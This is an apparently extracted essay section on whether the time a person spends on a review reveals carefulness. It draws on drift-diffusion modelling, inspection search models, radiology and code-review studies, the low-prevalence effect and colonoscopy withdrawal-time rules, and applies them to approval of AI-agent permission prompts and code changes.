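More elaborate methods use the whole distribution of times, separately for right and wrong answers. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) explains that the software tries a set of values, simulates several hundred decisions, compares the simulated times and errors with the real ones, and adjusts the values until the two match as closely as possible. Experiments suggest that the estimates mean roughly what their names imply. In studies the paper cites, people told to avoid mistakes had higher thresholds, people kept awake for 24 hours had lower drift rates, and people who had to press every key with one finger had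 longer non-decision times. All three changes make a person slower, but only the higher threshold is a sign of care.

Raw times can also conceal real differences. In the preregistered study *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, people with greater working memory capacity had higher drift rates but did not respond faster, possibly because differences in caution masked the link. *Response times in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)*, which applies the diffusion model to repeated questions about people's moods, points out that greater caution lengthens response times while a higher drift rate shortens them, so the two effects can cancel out. A similar masking could explain why Baysari's experiment with drug alerts found no association between dwell time and correct responses. If some of the slow students were careful and others confused, their results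 would have averaged out.

Approval logs rarely support this kind of analysis, because nobody knows which approvals were right. If an analyst treated every approval as correct and every rejection as an error, a reviewer who approved 97% of requests without reading them would appear to be 97% accurate. The analyst could instead let the two thresholds stand for "approve" and "reject", which doesn't require knowing which decisions were right. The fit might then show a strong pull towards approval, but not whether a bad request would have weakened it.

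Rejections are also scarce. The tutorial *Assessing cognitive processes with diffusion model analyses* recommends at least 200 decisions for one common fitting method and warns of unreliable results when a person gave one of the two responses fewer than 12 times. A developer who rejected 3% of permission prompts would have to answer about 400 to produce 12 rejections. Another method can work with about 50 decisions, but one or a few unusually fast responses, such as accidental clicks, can badly distort its estimates. An organisation that planted one fault a week would need about a year to collect 50 decisions on faulty items from one reviewer, and the reviewer might change in that time.

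### Do fast choices reveal intuition?

Psychologists have long argued about whether the time a decision takes shows how much thought went into it. Dual-process theories distinguish quick, intuitive thinking, which is fairly insensitive to the details of a problem, from slower, deliberate thinking, which takes them into account. Some researchers reasoned backwards from this distinction and took a fast choice as a sign of intuition and a slow one as a sign of reflection. In a well-known 2012 study, for example, Rand, Greene and Nowak found that people who decided faster gave more money to a shared pot, and interpreted this as evidence that cooperation is intuitive.

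Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, objected that choices also take longer when the options are close in value. The option most people clearly prefer will therefore look intuitive, and an experimenter can change which option that is by changing the choices offered.

They showed this with a version of the shared-pot game. Each of 175 people decided how much of 40 money units to contribute, knowing that every unit contributed would pay a fixed return to each of the four group members, including the giver. At a return of 0.3, contributing a unit cost the giver 0.7 and brought the other three 0.9 in total, while at 0.9 it cost 0.1 and brought them 2.7.

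| Return to each member | Faster half contributed | Slower half contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 (as in the 2012 study) | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 58% |

The faster half were more selfish when giving was expensive and more generous when it was cheap. (The difference in the middle row could be due to chance.) If they had decided quickly because of an intuition to cooperate, they should have given more at every price.

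In another experiment by Krajbich and colleagues, 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous division of money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but people also chose selfishly 64% of the time. The difference in speed disappeared once the researchers allowed for how strongly each person preferred one division to the other. They also created a difference by selecting data. In a set of 216 choices between $25 now and more money later, the two options took about equally long. When they kept only the 140 choices in which $25 now was fairly attractive, people chose it significantly faster than the later money.

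A similar effect could appear in approval logs. If most requests are clearly fine and the faulty ones are only slightly suspicious, rejections will take longer than approvals even if the reviewer examines every request the same way. When rejections take twice as long, the approved requests may just have been easier to judge, though a manager could easily conclude that the reviewer approves by reflex and thinks only before rejecting.

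Rand came to a similar view of response times. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) reported seven studies in which slowness reflected conflict, or feeling torn between options. People who gave everything or nothing decided quickly, while those who gave an intermediate amount took longer. When the researchers increased conflict, people slowed down and made more intermediate choices. When they encouraged people to rely on intuition, cooperation rose, but people felt no less conflicted and their choices became no more extreme. Conflict and reflection therefore seem to be separate, and self-paced decision time mostly tracks conflict.

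Cooperation could still be intuitive. Evans and Rand (2018), in *Cooperation and decision time*, argue that it is, based on experiments that force people to decide quickly or encourage them to rely on intuition. They treat the effect of time pressure as a separate question from what a freely chosen decision time means. Similarly, evidence that slow reviewers are no more accurate than fast ones would not show how accuracy changes when a fast reviewer has to slow down.

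Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) defended a more modest use of response times in *Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary on Krajbich's paper. They agreed that a fast answer need not be intuitive, but said that many dual-process theorists had never claimed otherwise. In some of these theories, noticing a conflict prompts a person to deliberate. The commentary gives the example of a problem in which Paul is 99.5% likely to be a nurse, based on the make-up of his group, but his description sounds more like a doctor. In one experiment with such problems, 81% of answers followed the stereotype. Yet people took about five seconds longer to give a stereotyped answer when it conflicted with the numbers than when it agreed with them. Many had apparently noticed the conflict and followed the stereotype anyway.

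I think this is the most useful result of the dispute for reviewing. A reviewer who spends longer on a faulty request than on comparable sound ones has probably noticed something, whereas equal times give no sign of that. But if the reviewer still approves the faulty request, the extra time hasn't changed the outcome.

Researchers continued to disagree about cooperation itself. The review *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* advises against firm conclusions about how social preferences relate to response times. It also notes that the faster of two groups may still have had plenty of time to deliberate. Similarly, a reviewer who takes two minutes when colleagues take four is not necessarily approving on instinct.

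### Other causes of slow decisions

People take longer over difficult or unfamiliar material because they get less evidence from each second of reading. This may partly explain why resident doctors spent longer on drug alerts than other prescribers did. A reviewer working in an unfamiliar programming language will probably take longer and miss more, so rewarding long reviews could favour the people least suited to the work.

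The way software presents an item can also add time without improving the decision. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made decisions with help from an AI's predictions, some of which came with a written explanation. Those who saw extremely persuasive explanations were much slower than the others, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared. Accuracy did not meaningfully improve. People with explanations relied on the AI more often, but much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. The slower participants may have made a real effort to weigh explanations that sometimes supported the wrong answer.

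Inattention can lengthen decisions too. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* concerns visual search, in which people look for a target that is absent from many of the screens. They took slightly longer to correctly report that a screen had no target if their minds had been wandering. There was weaker evidence that they also took longer to do this when targets were more common, perhaps because they searched more thoroughly. A longer time on an empty screen could therefore mean either more searching or less attention.

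A lapse of attention, whether caused by a noise or by thoughts of a holiday, can lead to either a slow correct response or a fast failure, according to *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?*. This may be why variability in a person's response times is a better sign of mind wandering than their average. *Self-reported mind wandering reflects executive control and selective attention* describes variable response times as a robust marker of mind wandering. In approval logs, though, times also vary because the requests do, so an analyst would have to compare similar requests before attributing the variation to inattention.

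### What long times can still show

The average length of a person's decisions is weak evidence, but the pattern across items can tell us more. If a reviewer's times depend on what is in the item, the reviewer must be taking in at least some of it. Suppose that two reviewers each see 20 changes of equal length, ten of which independent experts have rated as easy and ten as hard (the figures are invented):

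| Reviewer | Mean time, easy changes | Mean time, hard changes | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 seconds | 95 seconds | 67.5 seconds |
| B | 80 seconds | 82 seconds | 81 seconds |

Reviewer B is slower overall, but nothing in B's times suggests that the content of the changes mattered. B might have left every page open for about 80 seconds while doing something else, or might be a methodical reader who goes through everything at the same pace. Reviewer A must have noticed that the hard changes were different. This inference requires changes of equal length, because otherwise scrolling alone would take longer on some of them. Even then, the pattern does not prove that A reached the right verdicts, since under the model people are both slower and less accurate on hard items.

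Extra time can also accompany a change of mind. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, people answered reasoning problems and then had a chance to rethink. They spent 20 seconds rethinking when they changed their answer and 11 seconds when they kept it, and they rethought for longer when their first answer had felt less right. People evidently spent some of this time reconsidering. But in a log, rethinking that left the answer unchanged would look much the same as staring at the screen for that long.

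Whether people who take longer give better answers seems to depend on the task. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* found that more intelligent people were faster on simple tests but slower to reach correct solutions on hard problems, which took several seconds or minutes and had no time limit. On these problems, a short time could mean that someone gave up too early. The link was much weaker on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. If people fail these puzzles because they don't bother to think, those who take longer should do clearly better. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy among 391 people. Some of the slower people presumably lacked the skill to solve the puzzles, like the struggling reviewer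 in the model.

### From seconds to minutes

The drift-diffusion model was developed to explain well-practised choices that take less than about 1.5 seconds, such as whether a string of letters is a word, rather than long reviews. Myers and colleagues report that researchers increasingly apply it to tasks of one to three seconds. Lerche, von Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Diffusion Modeling and Intelligence*, gave 125 people 18 tasks and found that drift rates were related to intelligence. The more complex tasks took about three seconds on average, and a ten-minute code review takes 200 times as long. *Experimental validation of the diffusion model* (2017) notes that researchers have repeatedly been advised to restrict the model to fast tasks, so few studies have tested it on slower ones.

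A long review is also likely to break assumptions listed in the tutorial on fitting the model. The decision should have a single stage, but a code reviewer may read the change, suspect a problem, look up a function and run a test. Evidence should arrive at a steady rate, but a reviewer whose only clue is on line 150 learns nothing about the fault from the first 149 lines. The threshold should stay constant, but someone who has been stuck for a while may settle for less evidence, or may become more cautious because the decision is clearly hard. The tutorial describes both as plausible.

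Timing predictions are also less reliable for slower problems. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* (2016) compared questions that set intuition against deliberation with versions that did not. The questions had median response times of about half a minute or more. Response times followed the dual-process predictions for puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, but the evidence was mixed for probability questions, which people answered more slowly.

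Among the approvals discussed so far, the model probably best fits a familiar drug alert or a one-line permission prompt, which people often answer within a few seconds by choosing between two buttons. Even there, using the model requires known correct answers and decision times free of interruptions. For a long code review, its formulas can't give a trustworthy estimate of anyone's caution. A slow reviewer may still be struggling, because that requires only that poor evidence makes people both slower and more often wrong.

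A long review would fit the model somewhat better if the logs recorded a separate verdict for each block of changed lines, as GitHub Copilot's logs already do for an agent's edits. However, these verdicts would not be independent. A reviewer who spent five minutes understanding the first block might correctly accept the next four in a second each, and the short times would make those four decisions look careless.

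## Speed and accuracy in inspection work

Looking for one bad line in a long code change is much like looking for a crack in an aircraft. The reviewer and the mechanic must both find the fault and then recognise it as one, and extra time mostly helps them find it. Colin Drury, an industrial engineer, and colleagues built a model of inspection that separates these two steps. The model suits long reviews better than the drift-diffusion model does, because it doesn't assume that evidence arrives at a steady rate.

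### Finding a fault and recognising it

People search a surface by moving their eyes in jumps and pausing between them. Each pause typically lasts a quarter to half a second, according to *Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (1993), a research report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. During a pause, the inspector can notice a fault only within the visual lobe, a limited area around the point they are looking at.

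Suppose that the lobe covers 1/200 of the surface, that each pause takes 0.3 seconds, and that the eyes land at random. Each pause then has a 1 in 200 chance of falling close enough to the fault. The chance that the first *n* pauses all miss it is (1 − 1/200)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*n*/200). Since *n* pauses take 0.3*n* seconds, the chance of having found the fault by time *t* is

1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)

Here *τ* is 0.3 × 200 = 60 seconds, the average time needed to find the fault if the search has no limit. The inspector must also recognise the fault once they see it, which happens with probability *r*:

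chance of detection by time *t* = *r* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*))

With *τ* = 60 seconds and *r* = 0.7, the results are:

| Time spent | Faults detected | Gain from the last minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 44% | 44 points |
| 2 minutes | 61% | 16 points |
| 3 minutes | 67% | 6 points |
| No limit | 70% | – |

Each minute of inspection adds only 37% as much to the detection rate as the minute before. Halving a two-minute inspection therefore lowers detection by 16 percentage points, while doubling it adds only eight. Detection never exceeds 70%, however long the inspection, because the inspector looks at the other 30% of faults and passes them. According to the 1993 FAA report, extra time should improve this kind of judgement only briefly, after which it is limited by how much the inspector can tell from what they see.

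Detection has a ceiling only if the inspector judges the same fault the same way on every look. If each look gave them an independent 70% chance of recognising it, detection would approach 100%, and the average search time would be 86 seconds instead of 60.

The number of faults detected also depends on the order of the search. Someone who covered the surface methodically, without looking anywhere twice, would finish in 60 seconds and detect 70% of faults, more than the random searcher detects in three minutes. The same FAA report places real inspectors somewhere between the two. Two people who spent equal time on an item may therefore have examined different amounts of it.

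An organisation could estimate *τ* from planted faults, but if the search has a time limit, averaging the times of the successful finds would give too low an estimate, because the limit excludes the slow ones. *Search times and probability of detection in time-limited search* (2005), which concerns the US Army's model of how observers find targets, points out that finds are faster on average under a time limit. With *τ* = 60 seconds and a one-minute limit, the successful finds would take only 25 seconds on average.

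### Checking the model against real inspections

Laboratory results broadly support the flattening curve. In an early experiment on industrial inspection, changing speed sixfold changed accuracy less than twofold. In the example above, an inspector who took six minutes instead of one would detect 70% of faults instead of 44%, a factor of 1.6. Other researchers fitted a model with separate search and decision stages to the results of 416 airport screeners who judged 40 X-ray images of bags. The model accounted for more than 80% of the variation on average, but many other curves that rise and then flatten might have fitted about as well.

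The FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) gives separate figures for finding and recognising. Twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines each spent two days examining a Boeing 737 and a set of test panels. The panels contained 117 cracks around rivets that were long enough to count. From video recordings, the researchers estimated how often each inspector located a crack, and how often they then reported it. Five of the inspectors show how little the time revealed:

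| Inspector | Minutes on the panels | Cracks reported (of 117) | Located | Reported once located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 | 69 | 53% | 100% |
| 11 | 30 | 45 | 46% | 93% |
| 1 | 50 | 71 | 69% | 73% |
| 2 | 60 | 22 | 49% | 44% |
| 5 | 95 | 57 | 48% | 100% |

The time that the 12 inspectors spent on the panels did not predict their performance. Inspector 5 took three times as long as Inspector 7 and reported 12 fewer cracks. Inspector 2 located about as many cracks as most of the others but dismissed more than half of them, so a longer search could not have raised that inspector's detection rate above 44% unless their judgement also changed. The cracks in the panels may not have looked the way Inspector 2 expected. On the aircraft, Inspector 2 found 12 of the 13 most obvious flaws.

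These percentages are approximate because the researchers counted a crack as located only if the inspector paused and moved their head or flashlight for a better view. A crack that an inspector looked at and dismissed at once would count as not found. Distinguishing it from a crack the inspector never looked at requires an eye tracker.

Time looked more useful on another task, in which eleven of the inspectors examined 98 metal clips inside the fuselage. Each found between 12 and 21 of the 24 that were cracked. The number found was only weakly related to the time spent on that task (a correlation of 0.44, which could be chance) but strongly related to the inspector's average time across all the tasks (0.77). The 1996 FAA report takes this as a sign that deliberate inspectors do better. However, the three best performers had also been the most active in inspecting 737s, so practice might explain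 their results.

Each flaw that an inspector reported also added about 25 seconds, or ten minutes in total on a typical task with 24 reports. Inspectors who find more flaws will therefore tend to take longer, even if they search no more carefully.

The model describes what happens when one person spends more or less time on the same task. It does not predict that slow inspectors outperform fast ones, because inspectors also differ in *τ* and *r*, both of which an employer can improve. Drury argues in *The speed-accuracy trade-off in industry* that speed and accuracy conflict within a given task, but that changes to the system can improve quality and output together. For example, if the inspector's work card included a life-sized photograph of unacceptable corrosion, the judgement could be both quicker and more reliable.

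### Radiologists reading at double speed

A small experiment published in 2015 tested how changing individual radiologists' speed affected their accuracy. Researchers first measured how long five hospital radiologists normally took to report CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans (10%) at normal speed to 16 in 60 (27%) at the faster speed.

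Four of the five radiologists missed more at the higher speed, and one missed fewer. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.032), but that calculation treats the scans as independent even though only five radiologists read them. The experiment did not test reading more slowly than usual, which, judging by the model, would improve accuracy less than rushing reduces it.

In laboratory studies of chest X-rays, readers missed more cancers when they saw an image for a second or less than when they saw it for at least four seconds, but in some experiments four seconds was about as good as unlimited time. Readers nearly always noticed obvious cancers, even in a quarter of a second, but sometimes missed subtle ones however long they looked.

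Records of ordinary work are harder to interpret. In an analysis of almost three million cases from a company that reads scans remotely, radiologists averaged 13 examinations an hour in shifts with at least one error and 11 an hour in shifts without. Part of this gap is expected, because a busier shift offers more chances to make an error even if the risk per scan is the same. But among the shifts with errors, those with more examinations also had higher error rates, which the extra chances do not explain.

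In a study of 254 errors in brain and spine imaging, radiologists had not noticed the abnormality in about three-quarters of the errors and had misinterpreted it in the rest. They were reading about 6.0 cases an hour when they failed to notice an abnormality and 5.0 when they misinterpreted one. This is roughly what the model predicts, since hurrying should mainly harm the search. However, misinterpretations were also more common on MRI scans than on CT scans, and if MRI scans take longer to read, that alone could produce the difference in speed.

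Errors can even go with longer reading times. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* reports on research by Vladimir Ivanovic and colleagues that linked errors to busier shifts and to longer interpretation of individual scans. The difficulty of the scans probably caused both the errors and the longer times, as it can in the diffusion model, though the article describes the errors as causing the longer times. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* describes an analysis that found no credible link between speed and errors in either direction, partly because specialists can be both faster and more accurate.

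Lawyers have used reading speed as evidence. In a 2020 malpractice case over a missed bleed around the brain, keystroke records showed that the radiologist had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on a CT scan of the head and neck. The patient's lawyer argued that this was only half a second per image. But the number of images depends on how thinly the software slices the scan. Slices of 1 mm produce five times as many images as slices of 5 mm, so using the thinner slices would cut the time per image by 80% even if the radiologist spent just as long examining the same anatomy.

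### Lines of code per hour

Software engineers usually express review speed in lines per hour. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The programs' developers had followed the Personal Software Process, a method that has them review their own work and log their time and every defect. Because the logs include defects found after the review, such as in testing, researchers can estimate what share the review caught.

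Kemerer and Paulk found that slower reviews caught a larger share of defects, even after allowing for differences in the developers' ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found more than half of the defects in their code. A 400-line change would take at least two hours at that rate. A reviewer who approved it after two minutes would be working at 12,000 lines an hour.

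The result may not apply directly to approving someone else's code. Authors know what their program is meant to do, which should speed up their reading, but they may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect. Logging a defect also takes time, so some reviews were probably slow because the reviewers found many defects.

Studies of reviews at companies are larger, but they usually can't measure the share of defects caught. In one such study, summarized on CM Crossroads, 50 developers at the technology company Cisco reviewed 3.2 million lines of code over ten months. The study was published by Smart Bear, whose review software Cisco used. A fast review that found nothing, like a file that has no comments, may just mean that the code was clean. Another complication is that, in later research on other projects, changes that nobody discussed in review tended to involve files with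 a history of defects, and that history itself predicted more defects after release.

### Why people miss rare faults

Faults were common in most of these tests. About a quarter of the fuselage clips had cracks, whereas breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. This difference in how common the targets are affects the people searching for them as well as the statistics.

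In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched for a target object in crowded displays somewhat like those baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists further examples from mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards.

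*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* mentions both of the main explanations: people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner, and they also demand more evidence before they call something a target. In the search model, stopping sooner reduces *t* and demanding more evidence reduces *r*.

Stopping sooner is partly reasonable. Suppose that an inspector gives every item the same time *t*, that a share *p* of the items contain a fault, and that catching a fault is worth *V* seconds of the inspector's time. The net benefit per item is *pVr*(1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)) − *t*, which is greatest when

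*t* = *τ* × ln(*prV*/*τ*)

If catching a fault is worth ten hours of work, the best time with the earlier values of *τ* and *r* is 321 seconds when half of the items are faulty and 86 seconds when 1% are. Detection then falls from 70% to 53%, even though the inspector takes the best time in both cases. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* derives optimal speeds of this kind for methodical searchers. An employer who considers 53% too low values catching a fault at more than ten hours of work, and should allow more time.

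### Slowing down or taking it back

If people miss rare targets because they answer too quickly, slowing them down should help. Two research groups reported apparently conflicting results in 2007.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for a tool, such as a hammer or saw, among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Each person saw 1,400 displays of 3 to 18 objects. Half could press a key during the next display to reverse their previous answer.

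| Displays with a tool | Misses, no correction allowed | Misses before correction | Misses after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Many of the misses happened because people had fallen into a rhythm of answering "no tool" and pressed the key just before they registered the hammer. Those who could not correct their answers responded 231 milliseconds faster on displays leading up to a miss than on displays leading up to a hit. They also slowed down after a miss, although nobody told them they had missed anything.

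In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the correction key clearly removed most of the effect of rarity on the miss rate. Their conclusion that rarity has no effect when people can correct themselves is a little too strong, though, because misses after correction still rose from 4% to 10%. With only ten people in the group, the lack of statistical significance does not rule out a real increase. The result suggests that some people would take back an approval within a second or two if they could. They could do so in a system like YoloFS, which holds back the changes, but not with a coding agent that runs a command immediately.

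Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses of rare targets in a harder task. People searched for guns and knives in bags that the researchers had assembled from real X-ray images, as described in *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* (2010). In one experiment, people who answered too fast received a "speeding ticket". They slowed down, but their miss rates stayed high. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven attempted remedies, including forced slowing and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was to add short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms.

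The two results differ mainly because the searchers made different kinds of error. A hammer among toys is unmistakable once someone has seen it, so most of the misses that a correction key could fix came from answering too soon. A knife in an X-ray image may lie edge-on beneath other objects, and someone can look at it and decide that it is harmless. When knives are rare, searchers require more evidence before reporting one. The rise in false alarms during the successful remedy supports this explanation, since people who require less evidence will report more knives but also mistake more harmless objects for knives.

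The experiments also tested different remedies. A correction key lets people act on something they have already noticed, while a speeding ticket only encourages them to wait. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people given speeding tickets may have waited before starting to search, been distracted by having to judge the time, or not slowed down enough to overcome the habit of answering "no". Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later offered the correction option in a baggage task, and people still often missed rare targets. The difficulty of recognising the target therefore seems to matter more than the choice between waiting and correcting.

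Real inspections may involve both kinds of error. Fleck and Mitroff doubt that slips explain many misses in radiology, where doctors typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. They cite a large study that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. Slips are more plausible in airport screening, where screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag.

*Errors in visual search*, a 2024 paper, examined whether people consistently miss the same targets or miss targets at random. When targets were clearly visible, nearly all misses were random, so another look would probably have caught many of them. When targets were faint, people missed more of them consistently, and drawing attention to them reduced these errors somewhat.

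An organisation could run a similar check on its own reviewers by planting equivalent faults twice, far enough apart that nobody remembers the first set. If reviewers miss 30% each time and the misses are random, they will miss about 9% of the faults twice, and a second look or more time should help. If they miss nearly 30% twice, they are failing to recognise the same faults each time, and a longer review would change little.

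## Colonoscopy: what happened when inspection time became a rule

Colonoscopy is the best-documented case of a time proxy becoming a professional standard. The doctor pushes a flexible camera, the colonoscope, through the large bowel to its far end, the caecum, and does most of the inspecting while drawing it back out. Withdrawal time is the length of this second stage. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that are harmless at first but can turn into cancer, and usually removes them on the spot.

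If a doctor finds no adenomas in one patient, there may be none, or the doctor may have missed them. But over hundreds of similar patients, doctors should encounter about the same number, so those who find few are probably missing some. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom a doctor finds at least one adenoma. In *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* (2023), Rex cites a study in which each additional percentage point in this rate was associated with 3% fewer cancers appearing after the examination.

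### The six-minute standard

The standard began with very little evidence. In a 1997 study that Rex describes, patients had two colonoscopies in a row, and the second showed that the first had missed 24% of adenomas. Doctors' miss rates ranged from 17% to 48%. The two doctors with the lowest miss rates took about eight minutes on average to withdraw the scope when the bowel was normal. This led an American task force in 2002 to recommend an average withdrawal time of six to ten minutes.

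Better evidence came from a practice in Rockford, Illinois. Barclay and colleagues (2006), in *Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy*, compared 12 experienced doctors who had given 2,053 people their first screening. When the doctors removed no polyps (growths of any kind), their withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Doctors who averaged at least six minutes found neoplasia (abnormal growths, mostly adenomas) in 28.3% of patients, while faster doctors found it in 11.8%. American professional societies recommended a minimum of six minutes the same year.

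The Rockford doctors had chosen their own speeds. The slower ones may also have washed the bowel more thoroughly or looked behind more of its folds, and a required minimum time would not necessarily make faster doctors do the same. Barclay and colleagues called their study preliminary and said the effect of withdrawal time on cancer prevention was unknown.

### Three attempts to slow doctors down

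Later studies tested what happens when doctors have to take longer. *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (Sawhney et al., 2008) describes a hospital that asked all 42 of its doctors to spend at least seven minutes on withdrawal. *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* (Barclay et al., 2008) reports on a new rule that Barclay's group set for itself. *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (Zhao et al., 2022) is a randomised trial.

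| Study | Rule | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawhney and colleagues | At least 7 minutes | Trend over 23,910 procedures | No significant change from 0.48 polyps per procedure |
| Barclay's group, 2008 | At least 8 minutes, plus set inspection techniques | Before and after, one practice | Neoplasia in 23.5% of patients before, 34.7% after |
| Zhao and colleagues | 9 minutes or 6, paced by a timer | 1,027 patients assigned at random | Adenomas in 36.6% of patients at 9 minutes, 27.1% at 6 |

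The doctors in Sawhney's study followed the rule. Among examinations without treatment such as polyp removal, the share that met the time target rose from 65% to almost 100%. Yet the doctors did not find more polyps of any size. They may have spent the extra time on surfaces they had already seen, or waited until the required time had passed.

The policy also had limited room to improve detection, because it could lengthen only the 35% of examinations that had fallen short of the required time. If doctors had found a fifth more polyps in those, the overall ratio would have risen from 0.48 to about 0.51 at most. A gradual rise that small might have been hard to detect even with this many procedures. Some of the short examinations may also have needed only a few more seconds to comply.

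The Rockford rule set a target of two minutes for each segment of the bowel, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research. The doctors also adopted set inspection techniques, so the study can't separate the effect of the techniques from that of the time. It also had no comparison group. These doctors had just seen their own results, which Barclay told HealthDay (*Colonoscopies should last at least 6 minutes*) were so impressive that the practice had lengthened its examinations. Doctors who receive a target from their hospital may be less motivated.

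After the change, Rockford doctors who averaged at least eight minutes found neoplasia in 37.8% of patients. Those who averaged less found it in 23.3%, about the same as the whole practice had found before. The second group may also have improved. If they were the fast doctors from the first study, who had found neoplasia in 11.8% of patients, their rate had roughly doubled, but the published summary doesn't give their earlier results.

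Zhao's trial is the best evidence that extra time can itself increase detection, because it randomly assigned patients to the shorter or longer examination. The doctors knew which group each patient was in and may have tried harder in the nine-minute group. Still, the gain appeared where one would expect hurried doctors to miss things. In the proximal colon, the part nearest the caecum, detection rose from 11.9% to 21.4%, a gain of 9.5 percentage points, as large as the gain for the whole bowel. Detection by less experienced doctors also rose more than average, from 23.5% to 36.8%.

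### When added time becomes added inspection

The three studies differ in too many ways to isolate one reason for their different results, but the most plausible is how directly each rule affected what the doctors looked at. Sawhney's hospital checked the total time at the end, when it was too late to use any missing minutes for inspection. Zhao's timer let doctors adjust their speed during the withdrawal, and Rockford's rule of two minutes per segment made it harder to rush through one segment and linger in another.

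The starting speed probably matters too, since the search model predicts diminishing returns from extra time. In one randomised trial, four expert doctors spent either three or six minutes on a first inspection, and every patient then had a second, six-minute inspection. The first inspection missed 48% of adenomas at three minutes and 23% at six, so even experts could not make up for such a short inspection with good technique.

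The same trial showed a weakness in the adenoma detection rate. The rate counts only whether the doctor found at least one adenoma in a patient, so it was nearly the same for three-minute inspections (39%) and six-minute ones (41%), even though the faster inspections missed twice the share of adenomas. Sawhney's study avoided this problem by counting every polyp.

A later trial with 733 participants reported miss rates of 14.5% for a nine-minute first inspection and 36.6% for a six-minute one. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of nine minutes, because the group with the shorter first inspection had a more thorough check for misses: its second inspection lasted nine minutes, compared with six in the other group.

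Technique can matter more than time. When a reviewer scored 130 recorded withdrawals by nine doctors at a veterans' hospital, average withdrawal time accounted for 38% of the variation in the doctors' detection rates. How often they looked behind folds accounted for 64%, and how carefully they inspected the caecum for 79%. These percentages are very uncertain with only nine doctors, but they fit how a colonoscope works. A doctor who never looks behind a fold won't see an adenoma there, however slowly the camera passes. Withdrawal time also includes periods when the lens is too blurred to show anything, as *Development of a convolutional neural network-based AI-assisted multi-task colonoscopy withdrawal quality control* (2025) points out.

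A single minimum inspection time will be too long for some doctors and too short for others. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) reports that the best doctors achieve high detection rates in a short time, while weak ones need 11 to 14 minutes.

By 2015, American societies preferred the detection rate as the main measure of quality because, as Rex explains, studies had not consistently shown that longer withdrawals improved detection. They suggested using short withdrawal times to help explain why a doctor found too few adenomas. The time standard nevertheless became stricter. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) now specifies an average of at least eight minutes in normal colonoscopies, and the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) recommends an average of at least six, with nine as a goal. Both standards apply to a doctor's average,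 so a doctor can meet them and still examine a particular patient quickly.

### Finding polyps takes time

The standards use normal colonoscopies because finding a polyp lengthens the procedure. In the data behind *Is the Transverse Colon Overlooked?* (2025), withdrawals in which doctors removed polyps lasted over eight minutes (496 seconds) longer on average. An analyst who compares long and short procedures will therefore see more polyps in the long ones, even if longer inspection does not help doctors find them.

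Suppose a doctor inspects each of 100 patients for exactly six minutes, finds polyps in 25 of them, and spends another eight minutes per patient removing the polyps. The log will contain 25 withdrawals of 14 minutes, all with polyps, and 75 of six minutes, all without. Withdrawal time predicts detection perfectly, even though the doctor inspected every patient for the same length of time.

Real data can look almost this extreme. *Man Vs Machine* (Bhandari, Hlaing and colleagues, 2021) found a correlation of 0.97 between the number of polyps and withdrawal time at a hospital in Southampton, England. The correlation is so high that it probably uses the average time for each number of polyps, since individual procedures would vary more. The aircraft inspectors who took longer because they had more cracks to report are a milder example.

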